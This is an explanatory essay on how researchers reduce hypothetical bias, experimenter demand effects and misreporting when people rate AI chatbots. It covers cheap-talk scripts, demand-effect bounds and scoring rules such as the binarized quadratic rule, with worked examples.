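*Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) compared answers to hypothetical scenarios with the results of five field studies of nudges, which are small changes meant to influence people's behaviour. The researchers wrote four kinds of scenario for each field study and ran 20 experiments with 16,114 people. The scenarios nearly always predicted the direction of the effect correctly, but their estimates of its size varied widely. In an earlier poster on the project, Gandhi (2023) reports that hypothetical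 answers consistently exaggerated how people would behave, and that no kind of scenario was reliably more accurate than the others.

Stated and actual choices sometimes even respond to a change in opposite directions. Fitzgerald describes a vaccination study by Campos-Mercade and colleagues in which the two were strongly correlated, yet a donation-based incentive made people less willing to be vaccinated when asked and more likely to get vaccinated. Similarly, the ratings in Conlon and Schwardmann's market predicted payment across a range of games, but that doesn't guarantee that a particular change, such as an AI label or a more flattering tone, will move ratings and payments in the same direction.

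For PRISM-X, this suggests that the broad order of the chatbots is more reliable than the dollar amounts. The 10-cent gap between the personalised chatbot and the one trained on pooled ratings is much less certain than that order. The gap had borderline statistical significance, and a small bias could have created it or hidden a larger one.

### Scripts, oaths and follow-up questions

Researchers who can't sell the real product have several ways to make hypothetical answers more realistic. The best known is a cheap-talk script, which explains that people tend to answer differently when nothing is at stake and asks them to answer as if the choice were real. Lee (2023), in *Cheap Talk with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested such a script against the Bayesian truth serum, which pays bonuses meant to reward truthful answers. In one experiment, participants chose whether to donate $5 to children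 with cancer or keep it. In another, they said whether they would give up Facebook for a week at various prices.

| Group | Chose to donate | Median price for giving up Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 61.3% | $4.94 |
| Hypothetical, with cheap-talk script | 47.9% | $10.64 |
| Hypothetical, with truth-serum bonus | 45.3% | $5.03 |
| Hypothetical, with both | 29.5% | $11.58 |
| Real | 29.7% | $15.61 |

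The script alone closed about two fifths of the gap in donations, and the bonus alone closed about half. Together they closed all of it. According to Lee, people asked to think harder by a script have no reason to do so, while a bonus gives them a reason but can't correct a bias they aren't aware of.

For Facebook, by contrast, hypothetical answers were too low, because people underestimated what they would want in return for giving something up. The combined method's estimate also came out about $4 below the real group's. Lee suspected that the real group was asking for extra money because the researchers might make them deactivate their accounts and then monitor them. When Lee asked a new group to imagine this as well, the median rose to $15.00. Bids with real stakes therefore don't always measure the value of the product alone. A chatbot trial that makes people install software or hand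 over card details could distort bids in the same way.

Some economists suspect that cheap-talk scripts shift answers without correcting their bias. To test this, Lee checked whether the correction was larger where the bias was larger. Across six social media apps, the correlation was 0.36 for the combined method and −0.09 for the script alone. With only six apps, both correlations are weak evidence.

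An honesty oath asks people to swear, before the questions begin, that they will tell the truth. The promise is meant to make them feel bound to be honest even if nobody can check. In auctions run by Jacquemet and colleagues, bidders who had taken an oath bid more honestly than those who hadn't. Lee classes oaths as a method that addresses only some causes of hypothetical bias and so works only in some settings. An oath may keep a rater from exaggerating to be polite, but it won't correct a sincere misjudgment of what they would pay.

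In a certainty follow-up, the researcher asks people who say they would buy something how sure they are, and counts only the confident ones as buyers. Suppose 100 people say they would pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and 60 of them rate their certainty at 8 or more out of 10, including 35 who rate it at 10. The estimate of demand is 60 buyers if the cut-off is 8, and 35 if it is 10. Researchers need data on real purchases to tell which cut-off is right, and that cut-off may differ between products.

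*Understanding hypothetical bias*, a large review by Penn and Hu (2018), found that cheap talk, certainty follow-ups and consequentiality (persuading people that their answers matter) all reduced the bias. According to Quality Assurance Magazine's *consumer spending surveys may not tell real story*, consequentiality cut the gap between hypothetical and real spending by 95%. That figure warrants some caution, since studies that use a correction may differ from other studies in many ways.

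The reviews also disagree about choice experiments, in which people choose between products with different features and prices, and researchers work out the value of each feature from their choices. Penn and Hu list these among the methods that reduce the bias, but Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods of this kind overstated real prices by about 10 percentage points more than asking people directly. The two reviews may have covered different sorts of goods, but given their disagreement, a developer can't assume that a more elaborate survey is more accurate.

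### Giving raters what they rate highly

Researchers can sometimes make an ordinary rating matter without selling anything or misleading anyone. Kessler, Low and Sullivan developed a method for this, called incentivized resume rating, to study what employers look for in job applicants. They showed employers résumés that the employers knew were invented, then used the ratings to match each employer with real job seekers. An employer who rated carelessly or dishonestly could expect worse matches. Earlier studies had usually sent employers fake applications, which deceives them and wastes their time.

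The same approach could work for chatbots. A researcher could ask people to rate sample answers, then use the ratings to choose which assistant each person gets free for a month. The samples could be invented or edited to test a particular feature, such as length or tone, as long as the researcher disclosed this. The original PRISM study did something similar. After a participant rated the opening answers, the highest-rated chatbot handled the rest of the conversation, so someone who overrated a bad answer had to continue with the model that wrote it.

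This gives raters a reason to put their real favourite first, but not to be accurate about how much they like it. Someone who scores every chatbot 20 points too high gets the same assistant as if they had scored accurately. If researchers need prices, they still need something like real bids, though they don't have to honour all of them. Fitzgerald recommends telling participants honestly that only some randomly chosen decisions will count. Kirk and colleagues could perhaps have made their instructions true by awarding a few subscriptions by lottery.

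The reward also has to be something raters want. A person who uses a chatbot every day has a good reason to rate carefully if the ratings decide which one they get. But a contractor who compares answers to medical questions may have no use for the assistant. And someone who cares more about which company wins than about which chatbot they get can still give their favourite company the highest ratings.

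## Telling participants what the researcher hopes to find

A rater with no money at stake and no favourite company may still want to be helpful. Someone trying out a new chatbot for its developer can often guess which answer would please the developer and easily give it. In 1962 the psychologist Martin Orne argued that people in experiments try to be "good subjects", who work out what the researcher expects and then behave that way. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, list the clues Orne had in mind: recruitment materials, dealings with the researchers and the content of the experiment. Simply Psychology's *Demand Characteristics In Psychology* adds rumours about the study and the room it takes place in, where one-way mirrors and a clipboard can signal "science".

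Experimenter demand effects are easy to confuse with two other problems. A Hawthorne effect occurs when people change their behaviour because they know someone is observing them, as when a rater reads more carefully with a supervisor in the room. Social desirability bias is a tendency to give answers that look respectable, whatever the researcher wants. Either can occur when the rater doesn't know what the study is about.

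Researchers usually try to prevent demand effects by hiding the purpose of the study, with a cover story or by showing each participant only one version of the material. But they can't be sure that this worked, and participants may act on a wrong guess about the purpose. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, instead tell participants what the researcher hopes to find and measure how much their answers change.

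### Pushing answers up and down

Random assignment doesn't remove demand effects, because the treatment itself can change what participants think the researcher wants. De Quidt and colleagues illustrate this with the dictator game, in which a participant decides how much of $10 to give to someone else. Suppose he would honestly give $4 whether or not the recipient knows about the choice. When the recipient knows, he guesses that the researcher wants generosity and gives $5. When the recipient doesn't know, he guesses that the researcher wants selfishness and gives nothing. The researcher would then measure a difference of $5 when the true difference is zero.

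The same thing can happen when raters score two AI assistants. If they distort both scores by the same amount, the difference between the scores is still correct, as with overstated prices. But if they add five points only to the assistant they believe is the client's new one, the difference is off by five points in its favor.

To find out how large such distortions could be, de Quidt and colleagues add a sentence to the instructions, which they call a demand treatment. The weak version states an expectation: "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will invest more", or less, than they normally would. The strong version tells participants that they will "do us a favor" by investing more or less. One group gets the upward message and another gets the downward one. The two group averages, $a^+$ and $a^-$, then serve as upper and lower bounds on the honest average $a$.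 For a difference between two assistants, the bounds combine opposite pushes:

$$a_B^- - a_A^+ \;\le\; a_B - a_A \;\le\; a_B^+ - a_A^-.$$

The odd phrase "participants who are shown these instructions" makes the weak message true, because the researchers do expect people who read the upward message to give higher answers and people who read the downward message to give lower ones.

### When the bounds fail

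The method assumes that answers move in the direction the researcher requests, but some people might do the opposite out of irritation. To count them, de Quidt and colleagues had about 1,000 people play a game twice, adding a strong message the second time. About 65% moved as requested, 30% didn't move and 5% moved the opposite way. Correcting for that 5% barely changed the bounds on the share people gave in the dictator game, which went from 19.5–38.4% to 18.5–39.2%. Defiance could be more common among raters who dislike AI companies when one asks them for a favour.

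The method also assumes that the deliberate push is stronger than any accidental one. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody observes the honest answer. In de Quidt and colleagues' model, a participant's belief about what the researcher wants runs from −1 (certainly low answers) to 1 (certainly high answers). If the study's design hints at high answers with strength $p_L$, and the message asks for low ones with strength $p_T$, the participant ends up with the belief

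$$\frac{p_L - p_T}{1 - p_L\,p_T}.$$

Suppose a company's logo and a cheerful introduction to its "exciting new assistant" give a hint of strength 0.5. A downward message of strength 0.3 leaves the belief at about +0.24, so the participant still inflates the score, and the supposed lower bound is above the honest answer. A message of strength 0.8 brings the belief to −0.5, and the score is then a valid lower bound. Participants who expect researchers to deceive them will give any message little weight, which is another practical reason for economists' rule against deception.

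The message may also change a rater's honest answer. A rater who reads that the researchers expect low scores may infer that the assistant has faults, look harder for them and find some. This seems more likely when people rate a chatbot's answer to a medical question than when they choose how to split a dollar.

A simpler remedy is to tell raters that there are no right or wrong answers. In an earlier version of the paper, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) show that this should move answers towards the honest one, but in their main model answers become fully honest only if participants completely believe the statement.

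### How far people moved

De Quidt and colleagues ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants and 11 standard tasks, including investing, lying for gain and pressing keys for points. Under the weak messages, the gap between the upward and downward groups averaged 0.13 SD, and in most tasks it could have been chance. The strong messages produced an average gap of 0.6 SD, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06. The online appendix by de Quidt and colleagues gives the averages for each task, of which these are three:

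| Task | Weak message: less / more | Strong message: less / more |
|---|---|---|
| Share of $1 given to a stranger | 31.8% / 38.2% | 25.1% / 43.4% |
| Points from pressing keys, no pay per point | 1,370 / 1,320 | 1,020 / 1,620 |
| Points from pressing keys, 1 cent per 100 points | 1,880 / 1,940 | 1,800 / 1,970 |

Paying participants a cent per 100 points made them much harder to influence. Under the strong messages, the gap in key-pressing shrank from about 600 points to about 170. In other tasks, however, de Quidt and colleagues found that the messages moved people about as far when choices were real as when they were hypothetical, so the key-pressing result may not mean that ratings, which usually earn nothing extra for accuracy, are easy to influence. Attentive participants seemed to move more than inattentive ones, and women responded to the strong messages by 0.15 SD more than men.

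In the key-pressing task, the payment raised scores by 541 points when participants received no message. The weak messages bounded the effect between 530 and 588 points, and the strong ones between 177 and 949. Even the wider range excludes zero, so a wish to please the researchers can't explain why people worked harder for money.

### Trying to manufacture a result

Mummolo and Peterson tested whether telling participants a study's hypothesis makes the results more likely to support it. They repeated five political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people, telling some of them what the researchers expected. In one experiment, people chose between news stories, and the hypothesis was that they would prefer outlets friendly to their own party. Knowing the hypothesis didn't increase the effects in any of the five experiments.

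One explanation for the null result is that many participants weren't paying attention. Without any hint, 33% picked the right hypothesis from a list afterwards. Telling participants the hypothesis explicitly raised this share by 14 percentage points in one early experiment and 19 in another, so many still got it wrong. The null result is therefore weaker evidence about raters who read instructions closely.

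Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, the bonus increased the effect by 14 points in one experiment and about five in another. It made no detectable difference in samples from the survey company Qualtrics. So at least some online workers can produce the result a researcher wants if they think their pay depends on it.

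Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, imagined an "ill-intentioned" experimenter who uses strong messages to distort a result. They recruited 236 students from a university laboratory's pool, 756 people on MTurk and 732 on Prolific. To hide a real effect, they pushed answers up in one condition and down in the other. For example, people usually demand more to sell a lottery ticket than they would pay for it. The students asked $3.15 on average for a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning $10, and offered $1.86 to buy one. When the experimenters pressed sellers to ask for less and buyers to offer more, a gap of 93 cents remained.

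The opposing messages didn't eliminate or reverse any of the three real effects in any sample, but they did create a false one. Theory suggests that people will be less patient when they could have money today instead of tomorrow, but earlier research using the same kind of monetary choice had found no such difference. Winichakul and colleagues found none among the students either, even with opposing messages, but the messages produced a statistically significant difference in both online samples.

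The shifts were small, around 0.1 SD in each direction on Prolific, but the online samples were large enough to detect them. Shifts this small can still distort a comparison between two nearly identical versions of a chatbot. If one version's ratings rise by 0.1 SD and the other's fall by 0.1 SD, the resulting gap of 0.2 SD is statistically significant with about 190 raters per version. With 3,100 raters per version, a gap of 0.05 SD is significant.

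*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports on 2,254 participants from Prolific, who played a dictator game, judged a moral dilemma or took part in an exercise meant to change their attitudes to a group. Telling them the hypothesis changed what they believed the study was about but had no detectable effect on their choices, judgements or attitudes.

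De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review this research in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that demand effects probably have limited impact. They think good design is normally enough, and that bounding works well where doubts remain. The review is not a fully independent check, because de Quidt worked on the bounding study and Vesterlund and Wilson worked on the ill-intentioned experimenter. Its abstract also matches that of a handbook chapter the three submitted in 2024, so much of the evidence may be older than the publication date suggests.

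### A blind test of two assistants

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new assistant, B, is better than its current one, A. Each rater talks to one assistant without knowing which it is, then scores it from 0 to 100. The scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. B averages 67 and A averages 62. To check whether a wish to please could explain the lead, the developer recruits extra groups who read a demand message before scoring. In this invented example, the raters move about as far as participants did on average in de Quidt and colleagues' experiments:

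| Message before scoring | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 67 |
| Weak, expecting lower scores | 61 | 65.5 |
| Weak, expecting higher scores | 63 | 68 |
| Strong, asking for lower scores | 56 | 61 |
| Strong, asking for higher scores | 67 | 73 |

With the weak messages, the lowest plausible lead for B is its rating under downward pressure minus A's rating under upward pressure, or 65.5 − 63 = 2.5 points. Reversing the pressures gives the highest plausible lead, 68 − 61 = 7 points. B is still ahead in both cases, though its lead could be half as large as it looked.

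With the strong messages, the bounds run from 61 − 67 = −6 to 73 − 56 = 17. They include zero, so a demand effect as strong as that of an outright request could explain the whole lead, though this doesn't show that A is as good as B. The developer has to judge how strong the accidental cues were. The weak bounds are probably enough for anonymous raters in a well-blinded test, but the strong ones are safer if B's designer is sitting next to the rater.

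When raters move equally far in both directions, the lead survives only if it is larger than the gap between the upward and downward groups. At the average gaps de Quidt and colleagues found, the lead must exceed 2.6 points under weak messages and 12 under strong ones. By the same standard, the 0.28 SD drop in ratings that Abel and Johnson found for a story with an AI label would survive the weak messages but not the strong ones. This comparison is rough, because people may be easier or harder to influence when they rate stories than when they play economic games.

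The bounds also have sampling error. With 400 raters in each group, the 95% margin of error on the lower bound is about 2.8 points, so a bound of 2.5 isn't clearly above zero. With 1,000 in each group, the margin falls to about 1.8 points, and the same bound is clearly above zero. A developer who only wants to know whether B's lead is real can save money by recruiting just two extra groups, one that scores B after a downward message and one that scores A after an upward message. The developer could also ask the original raters to score again after a message. De Quidt and colleagues found similar shifts when they tested the same people twice, although raters may not want to contradict a score they have just given.

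Another check is to give both assistants' raters the same message, which should make their beliefs about what the developer wants more alike. In the example, B leads by 5 points when both groups read the weak upward message and by 4.5 when both read the downward one. The lead hardly changes, which suggests that different guesses about the study's purpose aren't causing it.

The calculation is simpler if each rater compares A and B side by side. Suppose B wins 56% of comparisons without a message, 53% when the message favours A, and 59% when it favours B. B's share is then bounded by 53% and 59%, both above half. The messages can call the assistants "A" and "B", so raters still don't find out who made them.

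### Raters with a client to please

None of these experiments asked people to rate an AI system. The most relevant are probably the ones about opinions and moral judgements, because participants lost nothing by giving a different answer, just as raters lose nothing by giving a chatbot a different score. They suggest that anonymous raters in a one-off online study won't change their scores much if they guess the study's purpose.

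A contractor who rates answers for the same client every week is in a different position from the participants in de Quidt and colleagues' experiments. The World Bank's *more experimenter demand effects* points out that those participants played for trivial sums, never met the researchers and had no future dealings with them to protect. The post contrasts this with trials of aid programmes, where people may have received life-changing amounts of money and may think their answers affect what they get next. In one such trial, firms that had taken part in a business programme overstated to the government how many people they employed. A contractor may similarly believe that praising the client's new model will bring more work. Of these experiments, Mummolo and Peterson's test of a 25-cent bonus comes closest to that situation, and the bonus affected some workers.

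Product research can contain stronger cues than a typical academic survey. An invitation to "help us improve our new assistant" sounds much like a request for a favour. A developer who invites people this way should use the strong messages to calculate bounds, and may find that the bounds are too wide to support any conclusion.

### Being watched, and believing the label

An observer's presence can affect people as much as a stated expectation. De Quidt and colleagues' appendix compares five studies of the dictator game that varied either how anonymous participants were or who was in the room. On average, people gave about 22% less when they had more privacy or when no foreign researcher was present. The difference between the two weak messages was 17%. Results from the individual studies ranged widely, from 61% less giving to 22% more, but the comparison suggests that weak messages may not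 bound the effect of having a researcher in the room.

Few studies have directly tested these effects in AI ratings. In a related study, *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) tested whether people use AI differently when they expect someone to check. Tabach recruited 21 people, mostly through friends and social media, to write opinion pieces with a chatbot. Twelve read a warning that an AI detection tool would analyse their text. In 1,999 comparisons, 251 judges then chose which of two pieces a human had written, and picked the warned writer's piece 54.1% of the time.

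Tabach's statistical test treats the comparisons as independent, but they all involve the same 41 texts. One or two unusually natural writers in the warned group could have produced the result. Warned and unwarned writers also copied similar amounts from the chatbot, and their texts didn't differ detectably in vocabulary or sentence structure. The study is therefore weak evidence that monitoring changes how people use AI, and it doesn't test whether monitoring changes how they rate it.

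An AI label can also affect users' reports when they aren't trying to please anyone. Suppose a company adds the words "AI-powered" to an ordinary spelling checker, and users report that they now write faster. If they believe it, this is a placebo effect, because expecting help has changed their experience. Demand messages alone won't measure this effect, because these users are reporting sincerely. A researcher could instead give two groups the same software, describe it as AI to only one of them, and time everyone's work. If the labelled group reports a gain but takes as long as the other group, the label has changed only their impression. If they finish sooner, the expectation may have made them work harder or with more confidence.

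Politeness could still explain a reported gain that the timings don't support. The researcher could test this by telling some users in the labelled group that she expects them to notice no improvement. If they still report the same gain, they are probably not just being polite.

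## Paying raters for accurate probabilities, and why it can backfire

A rater who wants to please a client can praise its chatbot without losing anything. If someone will later find out whether the chatbot was right, the client can give her a reason to be accurate by basing her pay on how well her rating matches the result. Suppose she states the probability that a chatbot's answer to a tax question is correct, and an accountant checks the answer a week later. A probability gives the client more information than a yes or no, because a rater who is 55% sure and one who is 95% sure would both say yes.

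The client could pay her a dollar multiplied by the probability she gave to whatever turned out to be true. If she reports a 70% chance that the answer is correct, she earns 70 cents when it is correct and 30 cents when it is wrong. But this rule rewards exaggeration. If she believes 70%, she earns an average of 58 cents by reporting 70% and 70 cents by reporting 100%.

### How the quadratic rule rewards honesty

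A proper scoring rule is a payment for a stated probability that is highest on average when the probability is the rater's real belief. Let $p$ be her belief and $q$ her report. If a rule pays $S(q,1)$ when the answer is correct and $S(q,0)$ when it is wrong, she expects

$$G(q \mid p) = p\,S(q,1) + (1-p)\,S(q,0).$$

As the economist Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, defines it, the rule is proper if $q = p$ makes this as large as possible, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The oldest example is the quadratic rule, which Brier published in 1950. It starts from a dollar and deducts the squared error, so it pays $1-(1-q)^2$ if the answer is correct and $1-q^2$ if it is wrong. Her average pay is then

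$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-q^2] = 1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2.$$

Her report appears only in the last term, which is zero when she is honest and lowers her expected pay otherwise. Raising her report $q$ slightly increases her pay at a rate of $2(1-q)$ if the answer is correct and reduces it at a rate of $2q$ if it is wrong. Weighted by her belief $p$, the gain and the loss balance only at $q = p$.

### Paying in chances of a prize

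This argument assumes the rater cares only about her average pay. If she believes 70%, an honest report pays 91 cents or 51 cents depending on the accountant's verdict, while a report of 50% pays 75 cents either way. Someone who dislikes risk may accept slightly lower average pay for more certainty. For example, if the value she gets from money rises with its square root, her best report is about 65%.

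Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, dealt with this by paying in chances of a prize instead of in money. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the rater wins a fixed prize if her squared error is smaller than that number. Since she either wins the prize or doesn't, her attitude to risk no longer matters, and she should simply choose the report with the best chance of winning. For a rater who believes 70%, the chances are:

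| Report | Chance of prize if the AI's answer is correct | Chance of prize if it is wrong | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 78% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 79% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 78% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Honest reporting gives her the best chance of winning, but only by a small margin. Reporting 50% lowers that chance from 79% to 75%, because the loss is the squared distance between her report and her belief (0.2² = 0.04). With an $8 prize, that costs her 32 cents on average, and a 10-point misreport costs 8 cents. A different formula wouldn't fix this. Healy shows that any other proper rule paying in chances of a prize penalizes small misreports less than the quadratic rule does for at least some beliefs.

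The rater also has to combine the two middle columns correctly. If she only glances at them, reporting 50% looks attractive because it earns her 16 fewer points if the answer is correct but 24 more if it is wrong.

### More information, fewer honest reports

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule on a question with a known answer. Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw on a screen the chance that a random draw had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, for example 3 in 10. They then had to state the probability that the chosen urn was red. Anyone who understood the question and wanted the $8 prize should have answered 30%.

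Everyone faced the same payment rule over ten rounds, and everyone read that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning. The groups, of about 60 people each, differed in what else they learned about the rule. Danz and colleagues counted any answer that differed from the stated chance as a false report:

| What participants learned about the payment | False reports | False reports when the stated chance wasn't 50% |
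|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance of winning | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Also how random draws decide the prize, in words | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Also the exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| All of the above, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Participants who saw the exact chances misreported almost twice as often as those who only read that accuracy was best. Their false reports were off by 17 percentage points on average and tended to move towards 50%. One participant explained that staying at 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. Attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported.

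A fifth group began with only the basic statement, but after each round they saw the chance of winning their reports had earned. They made false reports 21.7% of the time in the first two rounds and 34.2% in the last two, so the same people became less truthful as they learned about the incentives.

The calculator removed the pull towards 50%, which suggests that some participants had trouble combining the chances. Danz and colleagues estimate that this trouble caused about a quarter of the false reports under full information when the stated chance wasn't 50%. Another 38% came from the task itself, since people made that many mistakes even without the numbers. The remaining 37% came from something else about the incentives, perhaps because people wanted a decent chance of the prize whatever happened.

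Judging a chatbot's answer is much harder than repeating a number from a screen, but the same bias appeared when participants had to revise their estimates after seeing balls drawn from the chosen urn. When the right answer was well away from 50%, participants with full information said exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for those without it.

This bias can hide real differences. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study in which students add up numbers, compete in groups of four and estimate their chance of having come first. When students didn't see the payment details, men put their chance 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. When they did see them, the gap was 4 points and could easily have been due to chance.

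The same thing could happen in a comparison of two chatbots. Suppose raters believe that one chatbot's answers are 90% likely to be correct and another's are 60% likely. If a quarter of the raters report 50% for both, the average reports become 80% and 57.5%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 22.5.

### Testing the incentives themselves

Danz and colleagues propose two minimum tests of behavioural incentive compatibility. One is that people should report more truthfully when they know more about the incentives. The binarized rule failed this test, and so did the older quadratic rule, which pays in money. Under the quadratic rule, 39.2% of reports were false when participants had details of the incentives, compared with 25.6% when they didn't.

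The other test offers people the incentives without asking about their beliefs. Danz and colleagues showed 162 participants 11 pairs of lottery tickets, each with a red and a blue ticket. One pair, for example, gave a 96% chance of $8 on the red ticket and 36% on the blue. Participants chose one pair, knowing that the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting (30% in a second version). If the theory were right, most would have chosen the pair with the highest overall chance of winning, but most didn't. In the 20% version, 51% chose a pair whose two tickets had closer chances of winning than those in the best pair.

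This is a demanding test because nobody told the participants which pair was best, whereas a rater who trusts the researcher can report honestly without doing the arithmetic. The other result is more worrying in practice, because those participants had read that honesty was their best strategy, and many stopped reporting honestly when they saw the numbers. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage truthful answers.

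### Plain questions without payment

If people report better when they know less about the payment, a researcher may wonder whether to pay for accuracy at all. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared the binarized rule with a plain unpaid question and with a version of the BDM mechanism in which participants state the chance of winning a prize that they would find as good as a bet on the event.

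Both payment methods took participants more time and effort, and neither clearly improved accuracy. The binarized rule produced systematically larger errors than the unpaid question. The BDM version also reduced accuracy, but by less. People who were good with probabilities did better under the BDM version but not under the binarized rule. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from a research network Burdea belongs to, participants who found the BDM version difficult often put in more effort and became more accurate as a result.

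Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people paid under these rules reported more accurate beliefs than unpaid people. Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, note that unpaid answers tend to be noisier and to include more defaults such as 50%. Burdea and Woon (2022) suggest that results are mixed because accuracy online may depend less on whether a rule prevents dishonesty than on whether people understand the task and whether the payment gets them to think.

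### What defenders of payment recommend

Healy and Kagel argue that participants are mostly confused, not manipulative. They had pairs of students agree on answers by chat to learn from their messages what they believed. Students working alone under the binarized rule gave the correct probability 96.6% of the time on one easy question (60%) and 84.8% of the time for a coin (50%). Students who received no payment details were correct 92.1% and 93.7% of the time, so hiding the details made no consistent difference.

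In the chats, 8 of 61 pairs under the binarized rule gave at least one answer that differed from the belief they had stated. On a question about Australia's capital, one pair started from 90%, considered raising it to 95% or 100%, and chose 100% because the on-screen calculator seemed to show better odds. Healy and Kagel also tried the rule that rewards exaggeration, under which anyone who believes 60% does best by reporting 100%. Nearly 90% of students working alone still gave the honest answer. This supports the view that few people manipulate their reports, but also suggests that the payment wasn't what kept them honest.

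Healy and Kagel think the screen design may explain why their results differ from those of the earlier study in Pittsburgh. Participants there clicked on a slider while the payment figures changed below it, but in Healy and Kagel's experiment they typed a number. Healy and Kagel caution against saying that the earlier study doesn't replicate, because the two experiments differed in many ways. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias towards 50% in the original data, but those data can't show whether the bias would appear with a different screen.

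They advise explaining the payment in the instructions, keeping it off the screen where people answer, and telling people truthfully that honesty pays best. Danz and colleagues' results support this, since participants who read only a verbal description did about as well as those who read none. But Danz and colleagues are uneasy about relying on incentives that work best when nobody examines them. At the end, they offered a full explanation to the group that had not been given details, and only one of the 60 participants asked for it.

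Healy and Kagel also recommend a price list in place of the binarized rule. In each row, the rater chooses between a prize if the AI's answer is correct and the same prize with a fixed chance, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. A rater who thinks the answer has a 70% chance of being correct should switch to the fixed chance after row 70. Only one randomly chosen row counts, so she can pick the option she prefers in each row without calculating her overall chance of winning. The drawback is that misreporting lowers her chance of winning by only half as much as under the binarized rule. For example, reporting 50% instead of 70% lowers it by 2 percentage points instead of 4.

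Training can help too. *Experimental guidance for eliciting beliefs with the Stochastic Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism* (Burfurd and Wilkening, 2018) found that people reported less accurately when the researchers dropped a comprehension quiz. The case for larger stakes is weaker. An $80 prize would make a 20-point misreport cost $3.20 instead of 32 cents, but it would also raise the value of the consolation that draws people to 50%.

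Asking a less detailed question can strengthen the incentive to be honest without a bigger prize. Danz and colleagues suggest asking only for what the study needs, such as which outcome is more likely, and paying for a correct guess. A rater who thinks an answer is 70% likely to be correct then has a 70% chance of winning if she is honest and a 30% chance if she isn't. If a developer wants to release only answers that are at least 80% likely to be correct, it could let her choose between winning the prize if the answer is correct and having an 80% chance of winning it regardless. The wrong choice would lower her chance of winning by 10 percentage points, whereas reporting 80% instead of 70% under the binarized rule would lower it by only one.

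### How the question changes the answer

Even with a good payment rule, the way a question divides the possible answers can still change the probabilities people report. In *Compressed Beliefs*, Zihlmann (2026) asked people how likely they were to rank first in a random group of four. Those given two options, "first" and "not first", put the chance of first at 38% on average, while those who gave a probability for each of the four ranks put it at 22%. Both groups had the same incentives, and Zihlmann had followed Danz and colleagues' advice to leave the numbers out when explaining the payment rule.

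Zihlmann's explanation is that people drift towards an even split across whatever options they see, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. If $\alpha$ is the weight they put on that split, the two averages are enough to estimate it:

$$\alpha = \frac{0.38 - 0.22}{0.50 - 0.25} = 0.64.$$

Removing that weight from either average gives an underlying belief of about 17%, so people who looked overconfident in the two-option version were actually underconfident. The correction assumes that people give the even split the same weight in both versions.

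Raters could similarly give "correct" a higher probability when the only other option is "incorrect" than when the options also include "partly correct" and "misleading". A developer could measure this effect by asking half the raters each way.

### When raters have something to gain

In most of these experiments, participants had no reason to lie apart from the payment rule itself. This favours unpaid questions, and it isn't true of a contractor who hopes that praising a client's model will bring more work. Suppose she values each 10 points of praise at 10 cents. If her pay is flat, she should report 100% whatever she believes. Under the binarized rule she weighs the praise against the chance of the prize, and her best report is

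$$q = p + \frac{b}{2V},$$

where $b$ is the value of going from 0% to 100% praise (here $1) and $V$ is the prize. With an $8 prize, she should exaggerate by about 6 points and report 76% instead of 70%. With $80, she should exaggerate by less than one point. Here larger stakes do help, provided that she understands the rule, but experiments with urns can't tell the client whether real contractors would respond this way.

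Payment can also encourage raters to do research. *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs* describes survey experiments in which paying for accuracy improved people's estimates of school spending, probably because they looked the figures up online. Simply encouraging people to use a search engine had a similar effect. Such research is useful to a client who wants to know whether a chatbot's tax advice is right, but it would undermine a study of whether ordinary users can spot bad advice, because the answers would no longer show what users notice on their own.

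The binarized rule gives raters less reason to check answers as the AI gets better. If half of a chatbot's answers are correct, a rater who reads nothing can report 50% every time and win the prize 75% of the time. A rater who checks each answer and always knows the truth wins every time, so with an $8 prize, checking is worth $2 per answer. If 90% are correct, a rater who reads nothing can report 90% and win 91% of the time, so checking is worth at most 72 cents. At 99%, it is worth at most about 8 cents.

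## Paid annotators checked with questions of known answer

Paying annotators for accuracy requires someone to know the right answers, but if an expert checked every comparison, the annotators would be unnecessary. A company that buys thousands of comparisons of AI outputs therefore checks only a sample. One cheap way to do this is to mix golden questions, whose answers the company already knows, in with the ordinary ones.

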